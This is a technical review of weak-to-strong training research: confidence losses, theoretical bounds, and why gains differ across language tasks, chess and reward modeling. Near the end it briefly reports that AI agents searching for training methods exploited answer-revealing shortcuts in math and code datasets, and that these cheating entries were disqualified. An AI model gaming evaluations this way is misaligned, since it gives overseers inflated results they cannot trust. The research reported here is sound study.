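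Xu and colleagues compared the auxiliary confidence loss with plain cross-entropy on two reward-modeling datasets, training all the weights of GPT-2 and Qwen students. On HH-RLHF, where accuracies were between 66% and 70%, the confidence loss raised accuracy for all six teacher–student pairs, by 0.04 to 1.7 percentage points. On CAI-Harmless, where accuracies were above 92%, it helped only one of the six pairs. Reverse cross-entropy, which also favors confident answers, helped and hurt the same pairs. This suggests that the two losses work similarly, and that the dataset matters more than the choice between them.

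The nonprofit research group EleutherAI tested the loss with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student, using LoRA and an α of 0.5. It did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets. If the loss made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time. But two standard tests that also account for the size of the differences gave probabilities of 13.5% and 7.9%, so the drops in performance on the other five datasets were probably large compared with the typical gain. EleutherAI also estimated where its models would fall on the 2023 plots and found that the loss had little effect there either, so the two results are compatible.

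EleutherAI ran two experiments relevant to how the loss works. In one, a trained student relabeled its own training data, and a fresh copy was trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. In the other, the student trained only on examples where it was unsure, which was not convincingly better than plain training. At this scale, then, neither reusing the student's answers nor leaving out the examples it was confident about was enough for a reliable gain.

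Goel and colleagues' 180 runs on model similarity also used the confidence loss, but they included no comparison runs without it, so they don't show what it contributed. No published test seems to match the original conditions closely. The largest students in these replications had 14 billion weights, and the code that Burns and colleagues released uses different settings from the paper, according to its README. The evidence for a very large effect still comes from one family of private models.

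### More disagreement is not always more gain

The misfit theorem does not cover a student trained with the auxiliary confidence loss. The theorem applies to the student that best fits the teacher's labels. The confidence loss trains the student to fit a different target, so the student is no longer that best fit, even in a convex class that contains the truth. The theorem's guarantee that the gain is at least the misfit therefore cannot show that the loss increases the gain by making the student disagree more with its teacher.

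The misfit can also grow without the student changing any of its answers, as with any overconfident student. For example, suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 on a group of questions with weak labels of 0.3, and is right 60% of the time. The table shows what happens if the loss raises that probability to 0.825.

| Student's probability of "yes" | Misfit, KL(student ‖ teacher) | Gain in cross-entropy | Accuracy |
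|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 60% |
| 0.825 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 60% |

The misfit triples and the gain nearly disappears, but accuracy stays the same. If the student were right on fewer than about 58% of these questions, the second row would show a loss.

One could apply the theorem to the mixed target instead. If the hardened predictions are held fixed and the usual convexity and realizability assumptions hold, a student that fits the mixed labels as well as possible is at least as close to the truth as those labels are. Whether the student beats its teacher then depends on whether the mixed labels are closer to the truth than the weak ones.

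When the weak label is 0.3, α is 0.5 and the student leans toward "yes", the mixed label has a lower expected squared error than the weak label if "yes" is correct more than 47.5% of the time. If the teacher is well calibrated, "yes" is correct for only 30% of all examples with this label. The student's prediction therefore has to carry information that the weak label lacks, and nothing in the theorem implies that it does.

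### Entropy and mixtures of biased labels

Xu and colleagues come closest to a theorem about the loss. For classification, their inequality reads

student's loss ≤ teacher's loss − reverse cross-entropy + student's entropy + remainder

where entropy measures how unsure the student's predictions are. They conclude that confident predictions favor a gain, and they present the confidence loss as a method that lowers this entropy.

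However, the student's entropy can't change by itself. Reverse cross-entropy minus the student's entropy equals the reversed KL misfit in the table above. Making the student in that table more confident increases the guaranteed gain by 0.40 if we ignore the remainder. But as with squared loss, the remainder grows with the student's distances from the truth and from its mean teacher, and sharpening a wrong answer increases both. The inequality still holds, but it doesn't show that confidence helps a student whose answers are wrong.

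Making a trained model more confident doesn't by itself make it more accurate. Doubling all of its logits lowers its entropy but leaves every yes-or-no answer unchanged. Any gain in accuracy must come from how confident targets change later training.

Somerstep and colleagues give a reason to doubt mixed targets more generally. In their regression model, the original model and the weak data are both biased, so generally no mixture of the two converges on the true function as the data grow. The confidence loss is a similar mixture, except that it rounds the student's predictions. Rounding removes some biases entirely. For example, a student that gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 when it should give 0.9 contributes a correct label. But rounding makes the remaining errors worse, because a student that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 contributes a completely wrong label.

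### Expansion and self-training

Self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabeled data, is older than weak-to-strong training and has more theory behind it. Burns and colleagues cite *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020), in which Wei, Shen and colleagues prove that a network can become more accurate than the model that labeled its data. The proof has three main conditions:

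- Expansion. Small groups of examples within a class have many neighbors outside the group, so correct answers can spread.
- Separation. Neighboring examples rarely belong to different classes.
- Consistency. Training penalizes the network for giving different answers to neighbors.

The first two conditions concern the data, and they may hold for language tasks with suitable neighbors, such as paraphrases. The third concerns training, and the confidence loss doesn't meet it. Apart from the shared threshold, the loss treats each example separately and never compares a question with its paraphrase. It worked even though the proof requires this condition. Burns and colleagues also tried a rephrasing penalty, which adds this comparison directly, but it didn't help.

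The loss might still make students more consistent indirectly. A student with 0.52 confidence in its answer can change it after a slight rewording, while one with 0.825 confidence is further from switching. But this makes the student more consistent only if training increases the score more than its sensitivity to wording. Multiplying every score by three, for example, makes a student more confident, but it still changes its answer on the same rewordings.

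The expansion theory of Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan also has difficulty accounting for the loss, because its bound on the student's error rises with the student's disagreement with the teacher. For a teacher that is wrong on 30% of inputs, an expansion constant of 0.8 and a fully consistent student, the bound is the disagreement minus 6 percentage points. If the loss raises disagreement from 20% to 28%, the bound rises from 14% to 22%. The student's actual error might fall, since it could be as low as 2% at 28% disagreement, but the bound would not reflect that improvement. The theorem would also have to include the loss's effect on consistency.

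### More than a substitute for early stopping

By the end of the warm-up, the weak labels have lost most of their power to reverse the student's answers. The effect resembles stopping training early, before the student has learned the teacher's mistakes. The smaller benefit of early stopping with true labels fits this account. The training curves for different kinds of error also fit, since the confidence loss reduced the late decline that a weak model's errors caused.

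But the improvement is too large for early stopping alone to explain. Plain students gained 15 points of PGR when true labels were used to decide when to stop training. The same gain would raise the median PGR for the smallest teacher and largest student from 0.25 to only about 0.40, half of what the confidence loss reached. The comparison is rough because the two figures average over different sets of models, but the difference is large.

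The remaining improvement probably comes from continued training on the student's own answers. Suppose a teacher gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong. By the end of the warm-up, its student has copied 90 of these mistakes and made 60 new ones, for an accuracy of 85%. Further plain training would teach it more of the teacher's mistakes. The confidence loss tends to preserve the student's current answers and strengthens the features behind them, which may improve its answers to related questions.

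The loss also preserves the 60 new mistakes, which the teacher's labels would otherwise help to correct. This could explain why small students do slightly worse with the loss. A small student probably makes more mistakes of its own early in training, so the loss would preserve more errors. It could also explain the BoolQ result. That student may have learned little about the task by the time α began to rise, since its counterpart trained without the loss was only one point more accurate than the GPT-2 teacher.

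Large pretrained models are better suited to the confidence loss. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues put a few weakly labeled examples in the model's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. For the largest models, this matched or beat plain fine-tuning, so much of the information in their early answers was probably correct. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss did better still.

Oh and colleagues leave analysis of the loss to future work, but their model of a linear teacher and a ReLU student suggests how the loss might prevent the late decline. In the example from the previous section, the wrong labels on examples with hard signals influence the student much more than the correct ones late in training. The student's hardened predictions are still correct on all of these examples.

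| Training | Pull of the wrong labels | Pull of the correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13.2 | 2.3 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.5 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Confidence loss, α = 0.75 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

At α = 0.75, the wrong labels no longer dominate. This calculation covers a single moment in training and assumes the student has already learned the hard signals. A theorem would have to show that the student learns them before α gets large.

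### The built-in class balance

Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes", instead of fixing it at 0.5. If a batch of four has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the first two become 1 and the last two become 0.

Without this rule, a student that leans slightly toward "yes" on every question would train on "yes" for all of them, and its lean would grow. The rule also gives the student true information about the task, because the researchers had balanced the datasets. A student that answers "yes" to 70% of the questions in a balanced dataset can be at most 80% accurate, but the rule removes that limit from its hardened labels.

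The rule also produces some wrong labels, because random batches from a balanced dataset rarely contain exactly 16 correct answers out of 32. On average the number is off by about 2.2, so even a perfect student would get wrong hardened labels on about 7% of its examples. These are the examples closest to the threshold, where the student is least sure.

Burns and colleagues report that balancing had a small or neutral effect for most datasets and model pairs and significantly improved results in a few, so it is unlikely to explain the jump in the median. They give no figures, though. They also saw negative results from confidence losses without balancing or when the training data were highly imbalanced, so balancing seems to matter more for keeping the method stable than for producing the gain. For imbalanced data, they suggest setting the share from the teacher's predictions, which would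 pass on any error the teacher makes about how common each answer is.

EleutherAI's results offer a partial check. Its experiments used the median of the last 32 predictions as the threshold, but measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. This measure doesn't depend on the cutoff between "yes" and "no", so a student that only learned a better cutoff would show no improvement. The small advantage on 16 datasets, if real, must therefore come from ranking the examples better.

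### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results when parts of the method are removed. A useful experiment would use a teacher and student for which the full loss clearly helps, keep the weak labels fixed, and compare the full loss with versions that lack some of those parts.

| Variant | What it would mean if the variant matched the full loss |
|---|---|
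| Plain loss, with the checkpoint chosen by true labels | The loss mainly replaces early stopping |
| Plain loss, with the cutoff set at test time so that half the answers are "yes" | Class balance explains the improvement |
| Full loss during warm-up, then hardened predictions frozen for the rest of training | The student's early answers are enough, and updating them adds little |
| Hardened predictions from another model with the same accuracy | The accuracy of the second set of labels matters, not that they are the student's own |
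| Plain loss with a penalty for inconsistent answers to paraphrases | The loss works by making the student more consistent |

The first two variants need no new training, only saved checkpoints and predictions from plain runs. For the third, the student should predict answers to all the training questions at the end of the warm-up, including those it hasn't trained on yet. The fourth is the hardest to set up, because two equally accurate models can make very different mistakes. The researchers would have to match both the second model's accuracy and how often it repeats the teacher's errors.

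A separate test could check whether the loss preserves the student's early answers, right or wrong. For many datasets, researchers would measure the student's accuracy at the end of the warm-up on the questions where it disagrees with the teacher. If the student is right on more than half of these questions, keeping its answers is better than adopting the teacher's, and the benefit of the loss should grow with that share. Below half, the loss should do harm. Qwen-14B with the GPT-2 teacher would be a good first case, since the loss helped that student on SciQ but made it worse than its teacher on BoolQ.

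## Why the gains differ across language tasks, chess and reward modeling

In 2023, Burns and colleagues found that weak-to-strong training recovered a large part of the gap to the strong ceiling on language tasks, a varying part in chess and very little in reward modeling. They listed the contrast between language tasks and reward modeling as an open question. Their experiments alone can't settle it, because the tasks also differed in data, output format and training schedule.

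### The 2023 results

The table describes plain fine-tuning on weak labels, without any of the methods that Burns and colleagues tried as improvements.

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR with the weakest teachers | Above 0.2 | Close to 0 | About 0.1 |
| PGR in favorable cases | Often above 0.5, for the largest students | Above 0.4, when teacher and student were close in size | Almost never above 0.2 |
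| Effect of a larger student with the same teacher | PGR rises | PGR falls | Little change |

PGR can fall without any student getting worse. Suppose a chess teacher solves 30% of the puzzles, and both a medium and a large student reach 40%. If their ceilings are 55% and 80%, their PGRs are 0.4 and 0.2. With the smallest chess teachers, student accuracy stayed roughly flat as students grew, while the ceiling kept rising. On the language tasks, the ceiling also rose, but student accuracy rose enough to increase PGR.

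The language figures are medians over 22 datasets, whereas chess and reward modeling each count as one task. A median hides poor results on individual datasets. Burns and colleagues also replaced the dataset names in their plots with numbers, so outsiders can't check which kinds of language task had poor results.

### Differences between the setups

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling |
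|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 22 public datasets | Public puzzles, 50,000 for the teacher and 50,000 for the student | Private comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models |
| Student's output | Probability that an answer is correct | A written move | A score for each reply |
| Weak label | Teacher's probability | Teacher's most likely move | Teacher's probability |
| Passes over the data | Up to 2 | 5 | 1 |
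| Early stopping | Yes, by held-out weak labels | No | No |
| Examples per batch | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Accuracy from guessing | 50% | Low, since most positions have many legal moves | 50% |
| Related pretraining data | Probably similar questions | Games by players rated 1800 or higher | Not described |
| Student in the headline comparison | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | A model at the level of GPT-3.5 |

Some of these differences probably lowered PGR in chess and reward modeling regardless of the task. On the language tasks, early stopping based on weak labels raised PGR by about 5 points compared with training to the end. Students in the other two settings didn't have early stopping, but 5 points can't explain the difference between a PGR of 0.1 and 0.5.

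The chess labels also carried less information. If a teacher gives a wrong move a probability of 40% and the right one 35%, the label contains only the wrong move, while a soft label would show the student both probabilities. Chess students also trained on the same puzzles five times, which gave them more opportunity to memorize individual wrong moves.

A fairer comparison would put chess in the same format as the language tasks. Each example would pair a position with one candidate move, labeled by whether that move is the best one, and students would train on soft labels for two passes with early stopping. If PGR then rose with student size, the format would explain the chess result. If it still fell, the cause would have to be chess itself or the models' knowledge of it.

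### What the student can do without training

Weak labels might work best when the student can already do the task and only has to learn which task is wanted. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven of the language tasks by prompting models with either no examples or five correctly labeled ones. Most models did badly both ways. The largest models did much better, and with five examples they were competitive with fully fine-tuned models on many of the tasks.

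For these models, five labels provided most of the benefit of a whole training set. That would explain why PGR rose with student size on language tasks. Burns and colleagues suspect that pretraining had already exposed the models to many of these tasks indirectly, for example through simple science questions like those in SciQ.

Chess doesn't fit this explanation. The models had seen games in the same notation during pretraining, so they could attempt a puzzle by continuing the game. Larger models did this more accurately, and some students with much weaker teachers were less accurate after fine-tuning than without it. These students evidently knew a good deal of chess before fine-tuning, and the weak labels made them worse, which PGR doesn't measure.

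*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result in mathematics. The teacher was a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. It wrote solutions to problems from the MATH dataset, and the student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on all of them, right or wrong. The ceiling was the same student after reinforcement learning. The last two columns of the table show the PGR formula applied to the student before and after weak training.

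| Benchmark | Teacher | Student before | Student after | Ceiling | PGR before | PGR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 32.2% | 60.2% | 52.0% | 80.2% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| OlympiadBench | 9.8% | 25.6% | 16.3% | 42.4% | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| AMC 2023 | 22.5% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 57.5% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Minerva Math | 9.9% | 13.6% | 26.8% | 38.2% | 0.13 | 0.60 |

On MATH, the student was credited with recovering 41% of the gap even though training lowered its accuracy by 8 points. On Minerva Math, where the student started only slightly above its teacher, the same training nearly doubled its accuracy. Perhaps the student already knew the material but didn't give its answers in the expected format, which even a weak teacher can demonstrate.

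A head start over the teacher doesn't guarantee a high PGR, since the benchmark with the smallest head start had the highest PGR. The student also has to keep its existing ability during training. This may be easier with yes-or-no labels than with written moves or solutions, which reveal much more about how the teacher behaves. When Yuan and colleagues used only the solutions with a correct final answer, the student reached 69.2% on MATH, but selecting those solutions requires knowing the correct answers.

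The choice of models also matters. When Shi and colleagues used plain training on GSM8K, PGR was much higher with Deepseek models than with Llama 3 models. The difference on this one dataset is about as large as the 2023 difference between reward modeling and the better language results.

### Linear features and predictable mistakes

The gains may also differ because the pretrained features represent some tasks more directly than others, so that a simple output layer is enough to predict the answer. Burns and colleagues reported linear-probe accuracies only for language tasks, so their data can't show whether this explains the ranking. Running the same probes on chess positions and pairs of replies would take little extra work.

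In all three settings, larger students agreed with their teachers less, which suggests that they copied them less readily. If copying alone determined the outcome, PGR should have risen with student size in chess and reward modeling too.

In chess, a student can avoid the teacher's mistake and still be wrong. Suppose the teacher fails on 60 of 100 puzzles and the student copies 40 of those wrong moves. If these were yes-or-no questions, the student would be right on the other 20. In chess, it might find the best move in 8 of them and a different wrong move in 12. This could explain why lower agreement with the teacher didn't lead to a higher PGR.

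That explanation can't apply to reward modeling, where each comparison has only two answers, so a student that copies fewer mistakes must be correcting more of them. Those corrections could still be too few to keep up with a rising ceiling, or new mistakes on other comparisons could offset them.

### Results on open preference datasets

Newer experiments show that reward modeling doesn't always give a low PGR. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on six public preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They used two pairs of models, Llama 3.2 1B with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B with Qwen3 8B, and trained them all with LoRA. The table shows results for plain training on weak labels, averaged over three runs, with gains in percentage points.

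| Dataset | Llama gain | Llama PGR | Qwen gain | Qwen PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 1.7 | 0.32 | −3.1 | −0.88 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.73 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.7 | 0.73 | −0.4 | −0.89 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 3.1 | 1.23 | 1.5 | 1.61 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.9 | 1.46 | 0.8 | About 10 |
| RAIL | 1.0 | 0.56 | −0.5 | −0.19 |

The PGRs are nearly meaningless for Qwen because the gap between teacher and ceiling was so small. Dividing each gain by its PGR gives that gap, which was less than a tenth of a point on PKU-SafeRLHF and no more than 5.3 points in any row. The gains are more informative. Nine of the 12 gains in the table were positive, but the datasets that were easy often differed between Llama and Qwen students.

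Two differences from the 2023 experiments probably helped the students in these ones. The models within each pair were much closer in size. The Llama models had also been through chat training, which uses text like chatbot replies, whereas the GPT-4-family models had only been pretrained.

### Noise and conventions in human preferences

People often disagree about which of two replies is better, so noisy labels are an obvious suspect for the poor reward-modeling results. Random noise turns out to be a weak explanation. If each test label is wrong with probability *r*, independently of everything else, then

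measured accuracy = *r* + (1 − 2*r*) × true accuracy

Noise in the test labels shrinks every difference in accuracy by the same factor, so the factor cancels out of PGR. For example, with true accuracies of 70%, 75% and 80% for teacher, student and ceiling, PGR is 0.5. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, the measured accuracies become 62%, 65% and 68%, and PGR is still 0.5. The estimate is less precise because the gap between teacher and ceiling is smaller, but it isn't lower on average.

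Noise in the human labels can even raise PGR, because it hurts the ceiling model, which trains on those labels directly, while a teacher may average some of the noise away. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) gives an example from the Stanford Human Preference dataset. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights trained on 30% of the human comparisons and labeled the rest. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights trained either on those labels or on the original human ones.

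A separate preference model compared the trained models' answers with those of their starting versions. Across four subjects, the models trained on weak labels scored 55.8% on average and those trained on human labels scored 53.9%. The preference model may favor the same answers as the small model. But if preference data were mainly characterized by random noise, we would expect models trained on weak labels to score close to or above those trained on human labels, as they did here.

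Systematic labeling conventions are a more plausible cause. People who label comparisons for a company follow its instructions about length, tone or refusals. A large model trained on their labels can learn these conventions, which raises the ceiling. A student trained on a weak teacher's labels can't recover the conventions from pretraining and learns only the teacher's imperfect version.

Le and colleagues' tests across datasets support the idea that much of what a reward model learns is specific to its data. Students tested on a dataset they hadn't trained on were 6.4 points below the ceiling on average. Only about 1.2 of those points came from the weak labels, and the rest also appeared in models trained on correct labels. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reports a similar result for linear reward heads on frozen Llama features, whose accuracy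 on UltraFeedback depended partly on how well the training comparisons covered the test comparisons.

None of this shows that labeling conventions caused the low PGR in 2023. We could test this more directly by training the strong model on increasing numbers of correct labels for each task. If a few hundred labels bring it close to the ceiling, the task mostly relies on what the model learned in pretraining. If accuracy keeps rising over many thousands of labels, reaching the ceiling requires things the model didn't learn in pretraining, and we should expect weak labels to recover less of the gap.

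### Remedies that helped on one task

Burns and colleagues found a different best method for each setting. The auxiliary confidence loss had its large effect on language tasks. In chess the best method was bootstrapping, a chain of models of increasing size in which each student labels new data for the next. They used two intermediate models to replace one large step with three small ones, and used 50,000 new puzzles for each step.

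Bootstrapping improved PGR in chess, especially for the largest students. As the gap between teacher and student grew, accuracy kept rising with bootstrapping but leveled off with direct training. Bootstrapping brought only small improvements on language tasks and none in reward modeling, although those experiments were preliminary.

Burns and colleagues argue that this makes sense because only chess had a high PGR for small gaps and a low PGR for large ones. A simple calculation supports this explanation for chess but not entirely for reward modeling. Suppose the four models' ceilings are evenly spaced and each student recovers the same share of the gap between its teacher's performance and its own ceiling.

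| PGR at each step | PGR of the whole chain |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 0.40 | 0.61 |

Chess had a PGR of about 0.4 for small steps and close to zero for the largest jump, so a chain of intermediate models should help a lot. In reward modeling, three steps with a PGR of 0.1 each should still nearly double the PGR of direct training. Since Burns and colleagues saw no improvement, the later steps must have recovered less than this calculation assumes. An intermediate model passes on its own teacher's mistakes, and the next student may copy them more easily because the two models are similar in size. Somerstep and colleagues saw a comparable problem in their persona experiments, where a chain of models preserved the style of the answers but lost much of their accuracy.

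The remedy for reward modeling was generative fine-tuning, an extra stage of next-word training before the student sees any weak labels. Burns and colleagues trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and candidate replies in the preference data. They included the replies that people had ranked worst but left out the rankings, so the student got no direct information about which replies people preferred.

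The extra stage raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, even though the ceiling model also went through it. When Burns and colleagues also used true labels to decide when to stop training, which isn't possible in practice, PGR reached about 0.3 to 0.4, competitive with plain training on the other tasks. The replies may have leaked some information, though, because people or stronger models had written some of them.

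Burns and colleagues interpret the improvement as a sign that the extra text made the relevant concept more salient, meaning easier to find among the model's features. Greater familiarity with chatbot replies would have the same effect, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Either way, part of the low PGR must have come from the student's state before weak training, because the weak labels hadn't changed. Burns and colleagues suggest using the method in other settings but report results only for reward modeling.

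How well methods that protect pretrained features work also seems to depend on the task. Burns and colleagues tried several on language tasks without success. Le and colleagues penalize the squared distance between the student's final-layer features and those of the original pretrained model. This penalty raised the gain in 11 of their 12 combinations of dataset and model family and left it unchanged in the other. The auxiliary confidence loss raised the gain in 6 and lowered it in 6.

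On HelpSteer3 with the Llama pair, they also compared ways of limiting how far the student moves.

| Method | Gain over the teacher |
|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.7 points |
| LoRA with a lower rank | 1.5 points |
| Penalty on distance from the pretrained weights | 2.7 points |
| Penalty on distance from the pretrained features | 3.6 points |

The weight penalty is close to the limit that the misfit theorem would need for a nearly linear network. It helped here, but the evidence comes from one dataset and one pair of models.

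### Methods found by AI agents

The best evidence on whether methods carry over between tasks comes from Anthropic's 2026 experiment, in which AI agents searched for better ways to train on weak labels. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes three test tasks: judging which of two chat replies is better, whether a math solution is correct and whether a piece of code is. All three are yes-or-no problems with the same teacher and student, which removes several of the differences that complicate the 2023 results.

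With the tasks in this form, most of the earlier methods that Wen and colleagues tuned by hand had a PGR of around 0.2. The agents then searched for new methods on the chat task only. Wen and colleagues applied two of the best to math and code, allowing changes to settings such as the learning rate but not to the methods themselves. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, about twice the hand-tuned result. The other reached 0.75 on math but reduced performance on code.

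Wen and colleagues say the second method failed because it relies heavily on the student's answers from before training, which were much less accurate on code than on math. This agrees with the prompting results on language tasks. A method that draws on the student's existing knowledge should work only where prompting can bring that knowledge out.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system also supports this. The method it tested had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, but on production data it improved accuracy by only half a point, which was within the noise. The method combines weak labels with the student's prompted preferences, weighting each by its estimated reliability. It then trains the student on the combined labels, uses the student's new predictions to correct them, and repeats. Wen and colleagues found that the model's prompted preferences were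 too weak to correct the labels. They had asked it only for a single-letter choice, and they suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better.

The math and code results call for some caution because the agents also found patterns in those datasets that reveal the answers. In the math data, the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In the code data, the agents could group solutions by the model that wrote them, and some groups had more correct solutions than others. These shortcuts also worked on the harder test sets meant to expose them. Anthropic disqualified the entries that cheated, and the two transferred methods came from the chat task, where Wen and colleagues considered such shortcuts less of a problem. But a method that rewards consistency could still pick up the same patterns without anyone intending it.

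Transfer can be more dependable when a program can check the student's answers. Park and colleagues used the same method for math, logic puzzles, code and visual tasks. In their experiments on moving from a smaller model to a larger one, it reached the teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than training with the checker alone. Because the checker supplies correct answers throughout, these results don't show which tasks are suited to weak labels.

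### Whether any theory predicted the ranking

No weak-to-strong theory predicted the 2023 ranking, because the theorems date from 2024 or later. A theory could still explain the ranking if its key quantity were measured on each task, but none of the theory papers reports such measurements for all three. Mulgund and Pabbaraju describe their work and other theories as complementary views of the phenomenon. The theories also depend on different quantities, so they may rank the same tasks differently.

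| Theory | Quantity that matters | What it would suggest | Available before training a student? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit | Student's distance from the teacher | Nothing until the student has trained | No |
| Expansion | Links between similar inputs with the same answer | Poor results in chess, better ones in reward modeling | Partly, with correct labels |
| Latent concepts | How the original student compares with the teacher | Damage to students that start well ahead, as in chess | Yes, by prompting and testing |
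| Overlap of easy and hard patterns | Share of examples that contain both | Unclear for all three tasks | Yes, as an estimate |
| Overlap of features | Part of the teacher's error that the student's features can express | Unknown, since no one has measured it for chess or reward modeling | Yes, from pretrained features |

The expansion theory probably explains the chess results but not the reward modeling results. Moving a single pawn can change the best move, so similar chess positions often have different answers, and correct labels spread poorly between them. Rewording a chatbot's reply rarely changes whether people prefer it. By this reasoning, weak labels should work better in reward modeling than in chess, but plain training usually recovered less of the performance gap in reward modeling.

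The latent-concept theory of Somerstep and colleagues explains why chess students fell below their own starting level, and why similar losses occurred in math. It explains the language results less well. The largest models were already good at those tasks too, yet plain training on weak labels produced some of the highest PGRs.

Feature overlap, the measure that Xue and colleagues developed, is the most promising basis for a forecast because computing it doesn't require correct labels or a trained student. But they tested it only for ranking teachers. Ranking tasks is harder because the measure is an upper limit that may be loose by different amounts on different datasets. The theory about the overlap of easy and hard patterns also has some indirect support. One of the agents' methods, named after that theory, keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's own features.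 It reached a PGR of 0.75 on the chat task, but this shows only that the idea can be used to select examples within a task.

The original models and preference data are private, so outsiders can't compute any of these quantities for the 2023 experiments. The code, data and models for the tasks built by Wen and colleagues are public, so researchers could forecast the gains there. They could measure feature overlap and the student's prompted accuracy on several of those tasks, then publish a predicted ranking of the gains before training the students.
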